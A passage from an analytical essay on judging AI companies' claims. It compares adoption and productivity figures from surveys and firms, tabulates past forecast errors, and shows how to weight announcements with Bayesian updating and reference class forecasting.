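A 180% increase means $k = 2.8$, and output rises by 30% if $s$ is about 0.36. The two figures are therefore consistent if writing code is a little over a third of the work and AI doesn't affect the rest. Even instant coding would then raise output by only 56%. The model is rough because AI can slow reviews down, as Chen and Stratton found, and better AI may eventually speed them up. But it explains how someone can truthfully report a huge gain in coding while the company's output rises modestly.

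### What an adoption figure counts

A company can also choose among several true numbers when it reports adoption. On 21 October 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse, the company's personal AI agent. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them, or about 2.5 million, used it daily. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* describes internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed that over 4 million people used Muse in some way each week and over 3 million gave it at least one instruction.

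Meta's 10 million figure for Muse counts everyone who ever set up an account, so it can't fall when people lose interest. OpenAI's 10 million for its two agent products in July counted weekly users, which is a much stricter measure. Muse's weekly total was probably less than half of OpenAI's unless it grew quickly in October. Muse's accounts also equal only 0.3% of the 3.64 billion daily users that *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger together, though Muse was available in only two countries.

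The agencies that run official surveys have no product to promote, but their results vary at least as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from late 2025. The table also includes a Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and Todd's figure for AI-assisted work.

| What the figure counts, United States, late 2025 | Share | Source |
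|---|---|---|
| Workforce at firms whose executives report using AI | 78% | Allen |
| Workforce at firms whose executives report using language models | 54% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | Allen |
| Workforce at firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI | 18% | Allen |
| Workers who used generative AI at work daily in the previous week | 12% | Allen |
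| Work done with AI assistance | 5.7% | Todd |

The highest figure for AI use at work is nearly 14 times the lowest. Almost four-fifths of American workers are at firms that use AI, but people use it for less than 6% of their work. An AI company could therefore give investors a much higher figure than a sceptic would, and both figures would be accurate.

Part of the gap comes from differences in firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up under 1% of firms and employ 56% of workers. If all of these large firms used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be below 1% with every firm counted equally and 56% with each firm weighted by its workforce.

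Allen thinks such differences in what each survey counts are the most important reason for the disagreement, but they don't seem to explain most of the gap. Weighting the Census Bureau's survey responses by employment raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, less than half of the 78% from the survey of executives. Allen also suggests that Census respondents may report only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

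A change in a survey question's wording can also inflate apparent growth. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% when the new wording began to 24.6% by early October 2026. Comparing the first result, 3.7% in September 2023, with the latest gives nearly sevenfold growth. Multiplying the growth under each wording, which leaves out the jump between them, gives a little under fourfold.

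Comparisons may soon become harder again. Since 19 October the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", described on the form as the new name for AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces the change to an executive order. The new term might make businesses that use AI for simple tasks, such as writing emails with a chatbot, hesitate to report that they use it.

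A firm also counts as an adopter no matter how little it uses AI. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. But firms seem to have underestimated how soon they would start using AI. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The October figure was slightly above that range.

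### The forecast of AI-assisted work

The share of work done with AI assistance is a better indicator of economic effect than any count of users. Todd reports that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected this share to be 4% by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, so the forecast was about 30% too low.

However, the organisers had given the panel a poor starting point. According to a footnote in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, respondents saw a figure of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a study by other researchers. A later version estimated a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the organisers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. A forecast of 4% meant that AI-assisted work would double from the 2% respondents saw, while the rise to 5.7% was only a 39% increase from the revised figure.

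So the panel predicted too low a level but probably too much growth. If its members had seen 4.1% and still expected a doubling, they would have forecast 8.2%, which is much too high. The outdated revenue figure in the AI Digest survey caused a similar error, but those respondents also underestimated growth. Here even the direction is uncertain, because the range for 2024 is wide enough to include the 5.7% for 2025. This comparison is weak evidence that forecasters expect too little adoption.

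The panel's forecast for 2030 was 18% of working hours. Reaching that from 5.7% in five years would take growth of about 26% a year, so the forecast looks cautious if the 39% growth figure is roughly right.

The labs' revenue, which rose 4.8-fold in 2025, grew far faster than AI-assisted work. Some of that money came from consumers and other countries, and heavy use by a few professions can also raise revenue without much affecting the average worker. Allen notes that demand in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Paid revenue is hard to exaggerate and shows that customers want the product, but it's a poor guide to how widely they use it.

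### Jobs, productivity and output

Most firms have noticed little economic effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the executives' firms used AI, but nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

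The executives expected larger but still modest effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. At least one group is wrong about the direction, and executives have more say over hiring.

These small numbers are compatible with wide use. If AI helped people get 25% more done during 5.7% of their working hours, total productivity would rise by 1.4%, which few executives could distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in their business. If people worked 2.3 times as fast during those hours, as they did in the Copilot experiment, total productivity would rise by about 7%, which would be much easier to notice.

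The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease, and 95.7% no change. The figures were almost the same two years earlier. The survey counts firms rather than jobs, so a few large employers could cut many positions and barely change the percentages, but the answers were similar for firms of every size.

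Chen and Stratton also found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI agents. They can rule out a fall in total staff of more than 2.9%. For engineers, who are most exposed to these tools, they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so substantial job losses among programmers remain possible. Employment figures also wouldn't show changes in pay or shorter working hours. Most of these studies end in early 2026, before agents came into wide use that autumn, although Todd still saw no large effects on employment or GDP in October.

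### Which claims ran ahead of the evidence

The claims that most exceeded the results were about what AI does for a whole company or economy. The Copilot result was sound for the one task it covered, but the suggested effect on growth assumed that the gain would carry over to other programming work and then to finished products. The gain mostly shrank at both steps. Altman's prediction that agents would materially change companies' output in 2025 failed for much the same reason. Part of the error is surely ordinary optimism, since METR's programmers had nothing to sell and still mistakenly believed they had saved a fifth of their time.

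Claims about the number of users held up better when read literally. Meta's figure of 10 million accounts may well be accurate, and would mislead only someone who took it to mean 10 million regular users. Zuckerberg also said that early purchases through Muse were "above what any of us expected", and that Meta had to get its payment processor to raise credit limits as a result. Saying this is good publicity for Meta, but if it's true, even Meta underestimated demand.

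Sceptics made mistakes about adoption too. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", based on Census survey data. Adoption among firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison's updated chart shows adoption among those firms rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, with both figures based on the survey's new wording. Apollo had mistaken a brief dip for a trend, and a forecaster who relied on its chart would have greatly underestimated large firms' use of AI a year later.

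## What the cases have in common and how to weight a new announcement

The table compares the eight bodies of evidence. Energy and the AI labs' results have two rows each because the errors within them differed so much.

| Case | Who spoke | What they claimed | Direction of error | Size | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collections of old forecasts | Experts and futurists, few with a product | Which technologies would arrive, and when | Mostly overshoot, once open predictions count | RAND experts' median delay ratio above 1.5 | Decades later, and graders disagree |
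| Energy: solar | Official agencies and modellers | Capacity and cost | Undershoot | 12 times the capacity in the scenario for 2025 | Yes, every year |
| Energy: green hydrogen | Developers | Opening dates | Overshoot | Virtually nothing on the 2021 list opened on time | Only when the date came |
| IBM's demonstrations | Vendor | Useful translation in three to five years, expert cancer advice | Overshoot | Delay ratio of 4.4 to 7.3 for translation | Hardly, at the time |
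| Driverless cars | Vendors | Launch dates and fleet sizes | Overshoot | Median delay ratio at least 2.1 | Only when the date came |
| AI labs: test scores | Vendors | What a model can do now | None to large overshoot | 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the test setup | Often within days |
| AI labs: proofs | Vendors | That a proof is correct | None in 2026 | None | Yes, by computer |
| AI leaders' predictions | Vendors | What AI would do within a year or two | Mild overshoot | Delay ratio typically 1 to 2 | Later, and the wording is vague |
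| Outside forecasters of AI | Experts, superforecasters, researchers | Test scores, revenue, milestones | Mostly undershoot | Under 2 years instead of 29 for a famous mathematical problem | Yes, with questions fixed in advance |
| Productivity and use | Vendors and researchers | Time saved, users, effect on output | Overshoot on output, little on user counts | 56% less time on one task, no clear rise in finished projects | Only with experiments or company records |

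### Where the pattern holds and where it breaks

Companies made their smallest errors where an outsider could check the claim on the day of the announcement. Anyone could run the labs' Lean proofs, and the proofs were correct. For test scores, readers also had to check how the test was set up. Companies usually missed their dates, and their worst predictions were about effects on whole companies or on medicine. Forecasters with no product to sell also had trouble predicting economic effects. Among the long-range forecasts that Mullins checked, those about the economy were the least accurate.

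It is more useful to ask whether anyone can check a claim today than whether anyone will be able to check it eventually. It is easy to see whether a green hydrogen plant has opened, yet developers still missed nearly all their dates. The same goes for driverless cars. The prospect of a check in several years seems to do little to restrain companies' promises, perhaps because they get the attention and investment first.

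The speaker's interests predict the direction of the error less well than the table suggests. RAND's experts had nothing to sell but still overshot, the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected far too much of hydrogen, and OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Companies tend to name dates for events they hope for, while survey organisers ask outsiders for numbers. Few questions went to both groups, so we can't tell from these cases how much of the error comes from having something to sell and how much from the type of question.

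Extending measured trends also fails in some cases. It would have produced more accurate forecasts than the official outlooks for solar and nuclear power, but it would have overstated Waymo's growth in 2026.

### Splitting the announcement

Suppose a lab announces in January that its new agent can keep a small firm's accounts, that customers will be able to buy it in six months, and that two million people have already signed up for the lab's older bookkeeping tool. The lab adds that small businesses will soon be free of paperwork. A forecaster needs separate estimates for the agent's ability, the release date and the number of users. The claim about paperwork has no date and no measure, so it shouldn't change the forecast.

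Real announcements often need to be split into finer claims. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counts as 722 papers. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was supplying Lean versions of "many of the proofs". The proofs with Lean versions need almost no discount for correctness, but a mathematician still has to read the others. How good the model is at mathematics is a separate claim, which OpenAI made easier to judge by publishing statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. Labs rarely do this.

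A page of test scores may need splitting too. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun as saying that Meta's Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks". If so, every score could be accurate even though no single model produced them all.

### Updating on a claim of fact

The forecaster should first write down what would make the claim true. For the bookkeeping agent, it could be that an accountant would accept its monthly accounts unchanged at least nine times in ten. The next step is to estimate how probable this was before the announcement, and then update by odds:

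$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a claim has a 20% prior probability of being true, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the lab would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the posterior probability is 0.75/1.75, or 43%. The announcement more than doubles the probability, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

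An outside group then tests the agent on accounts the lab has never seen. If the agent would pass with probability 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. The agent passes, which raises the odds to 6.75 and the probability to 87%. A failure would have lowered the probability to 8%.

These numbers are only illustrations, and the 0.3 is the hardest to estimate. If labs announced claims of this kind in a tenth of the cases where they were false, the announcement alone would raise the probability to 69%. If they did so in six-tenths of those cases, it would raise the probability to only 27%. Judging by the record, this rate should be close to zero for a proof released as a Lean file, because anyone could expose a false one within hours. It should be high for a bare statement that an agent "can" do something, because a single success is enough to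 make the statement true.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the announcement and the test are independent once we know whether the claim is true. This means that false claims that labs announce must be no more likely to pass the test than false claims they don't announce. That assumption often fails. Suppose the outsiders reuse the lab's own test questions, and half of all false announcements happen because those questions leaked into the training data. If a model trained on the questions passes with probability 0.9, and any other model that falls short of the claim passes with probability 0.1, then a falsely announced model passes half the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 9 to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability that the claim is true rises to only 57%.

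It is even easier to mistake news coverage for new evidence. Two articles that repeat the lab's announcement add no evidence, but someone who counted each as another likelihood ratio of 3 would get odds of 0.25 × 27 = 6.75, the same as someone who had seen the independent test.

The best outside test is therefore one that the lab did not use while building the system. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collects 24 studies of self-improving AI in which gains during development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate test. In 11 of them, the development score and the separate test disagreed about the same systems. For example, one rose while the other stayed flat or fell. The 24 studies were chosen because of the mismatch, so they don't show how common it is. Most of the studies examined didn't report both scores in a form that would reveal a mismatch.

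Forecasters usually don't have a second measurement to check a company's claim against. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. A difference isn't proof of exaggeration, but readers often can't tell which test setup a developer used. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test.

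Companies that let anyone download their models are little better. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on such models and found that eight included a third party's evaluation. In 22, some or all of the competitors' scores came from other reports, which may have used different test setups.

### Turning an announced date into a range

Planners of roads and railways have a standard method for using past outcomes, called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, finding out how their outcomes were distributed, and placing the new project in that distribution.

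He illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to take 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished after eight years, a delay ratio of 3.2 to 5.3.

The teams that gave up belong in the calculation, as do predictions that are still open. Counting those teams moves the median from around the middle of the seven-to-ten-year range to near the top.

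The bookkeeping agent most closely matches company leaders' short-range predictions about AI, which delay ratios of 1 to 3 fit reasonably well. Multiplying six months by these ratios gives six to 18 months, or July of this year to July of next year.

The range also needs a probability. Suppose that of ten similar promises, eight came true, with ratios of 1, 1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2, 2.5 and 3, and two are still open after more than three times the announced wait. The median is 1.9, which puts the agent's arrival at about 11 months. It has an 80% chance of arriving within 18 months, and the remaining 20% covers both a later arrival and none at all. Leaving out the open promises would raise the chance of arrival by month 18 to 100%.

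If a year passes and the agent still isn't on sale, the same ten promises can be used to update the forecast. Six of them came true within twice the promised time. Of the other four, two came true within three times the promised time, so the chance that the agent goes on sale in the next six months is 50%.

Recent promises need more care, because one that is open at a ratio of 1.2 may yet arrive at 1.3. Suppose that two of ten promises came true on time, two are recent and still open at 1.2, and three of the other six came true by a ratio of 2. The recent pair count as outstanding up to 1.2, and after that we use only the other six:

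$$\text{share outstanding at a ratio of 2} = \frac{8}{10}\times\frac{3}{6} = 40\%$$

Dropping the recent promises altogether would give 37.5%, and treating them as failures would give 50%. Statisticians know this method as the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

A single multiplier would lose most of this information. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* cites data on 437 pipeline projects with a mean schedule overrun of 17% and a median of zero. Adding 17% to every schedule would be too much for at least half of the projects and far too little for the worst ones.

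Which part of the range to plan for depends on how much harm a wrong forecast would do. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting* that a rail project's budget needs 40% added for an even chance of being enough, and 68% for a 90% chance. Similarly, a firm that only wants to try the bookkeeping agent can plan on month 11, but one that would have nobody to do its accounts without it should plan on month 18 or later.

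### Converting adoption to one measure

Adoption figures need converting to a common unit before a forecaster discounts them. In 2018 Waymo spoke of a potential million trips a day, and its target for the end of 2026 is a million a week. Half a million weekly trips is half of the newer figure but 7% of the older one, so a reader who missed the change of unit would badly misjudge the company's progress.

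The bookkeeping tool's two million sign-ups count accounts, not daily users. About a quarter of the people who had set up Meta's Muse used it daily, and the same share would give the bookkeeping tool 500,000 daily users. Muse is a different kind of product, so the true number could easily be half or twice that.

A forecaster also has to convert the share of workers who use AI into the share of work done with it. In late 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, while people did 5.7% of their work with AI, or about 0.14 percentage points of work for each percentage point of users. If a company announced that 60% of its customers' employees used AI, then at the same ratio they would do about 8% of their work with it. This ratio combines figures from different sources and should rise as people give agents longer tasks, so it is good only for a rough check.

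After the conversion, the right adjustment may be upwards. Outside forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025, but predictions about the output of whole companies were too high.

### Ways to discount badly

Applying the same discount to every claim makes some forecasts too high and others too low. Half of the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020 is still nearly 400 times the number Tesla has now, while half of Astra's 99.9% is about 50%, well below even the stricter score of 62.7%. A percentage discount doesn't work at all for a proof, which is either correct or not.

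A forecaster can also use too many discounts. Mullins tried and failed to build a model that would predict which forecasts were accurate. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the length of the forecast had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which matching on more features improved the estimates but left fewer projects to compare, which made the results less reliable. The record can probably support separate discounts for proofs, test scores, dates, user counts and economic effects, but not for much finer categories.

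Forecasters can also discount twice, by treating an already sceptical forecast as if it were a company's. For example, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel cautiously expected a METR time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Halving that to allow for hype would have given 1.7 hours, but METR measured more than three hours within weeks.

Once an independent test has confirmed an AI model's score, a forecaster should drop the part of the discount that covered possible exaggeration of the score, and keep the part that covers the difference between a test and ordinary use. British government planners follow a similar rule for cost estimates. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a construction project estimated at £100 million, to which planners add £66 million because such estimates tend to be optimistic. They then spend £10 million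 on removing a risk that would have cost £30 million. Since the allowance had covered that risk, they reduce it to £36 million, which brings the total, including the £10 million, to £146 million. Leaving the allowance unchanged would have given £176 million.

Too much doubt can also lead to bad decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which using past overruns to correct the estimates would have stopped some projects that lost money but also some worthwhile ones.

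Forecasters can easily mistake a company's silence about a capability for a lack of it. OpenAI's October results came from an internal model that customers couldn't use, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Anyone who judged AI's mathematical ability by the products on sale would have rated it much too low.

How much a lab's silence should lower a forecast depends on how often the lab would announce a real ability. With the earlier numbers, a lab stays silent with probability 0.1 if it has the ability and 0.7 if it doesn't, so silence lowers a 20% prior to 3%. But a lab might announce a real ability only half the time, for security or competitive reasons. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.7 and lowers the prior only to 15%.

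A company's silence sometimes deserves more suspicion than it gets. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the people receiving the information were too trusting when they heard nothing. A lab that launches a model with a page of scores but leaves out the result on its own test, as OpenAI did with GDPval, is much like the people who withheld information. Silence about a model the lab hasn't launched is weaker evidence of a bad result.

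### Few cases, chosen by hand

These delay ratios rest on a handful of cases, most of them chosen because they were famous. The driverless car median comes from eight promises, and the comparison with Todd's range used four predictions. Transport planners have much more data. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* adds more past projects to each class and covers schedules and benefits as well as costs.

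Even a fair sample this small supports only a rough range. If a new promise is no different in kind from $n$ past ones, each of the $n+1$ promises is equally likely to have the lowest ratio or the highest, so

$$P(\text{new ratio falls within the past range}) = \frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

If a new promise is comparable to past ones, the chance that its ratio falls between their lowest and highest ratios is 60% with four past promises and 78% with eight. A forecaster who treats the lowest and highest of four ratios as near-certain limits is therefore badly overconfident.

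The samples are also biased. Choosing famous failures pushes the ratios up, while entering open promises at their minimum values pulls them down, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman's curriculum story is also a selected case, since people might not retell it if the team had finished in two years.

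But anyone who plans around an announcement has to use some ratio. Accepting the lab's date assumes a ratio of exactly 1, and ignoring it assumes a very large one. The evidence for either is weaker than the evidence for a ratio between 1 and 3. A sensible precaution is to check whether the decision changes within that range. A firm choosing between a one-year and a three-year contract with its bookkeeper should probably take the shorter one whether the agent arrives in six months or 18. If the choice did depend on the date, the firm could look for a contract it can cancel.

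The ratios could also go out of date if companies adapt to them. Cantarelli and colleagues report a concern that sponsors of public projects submit low estimates because they know officials will add to them. Similarly, a lab that knew its customers tripled its timelines could announce two months when it expected six, and the old ratios would be too small.

A better sample would be easy to collect. Someone could record every dated promise from each lab's launch events, including the dull ones, before anyone knows which will come true. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend much the same to construction planners, who they say should first gather a large pool of projects and then select from it by stated criteria.
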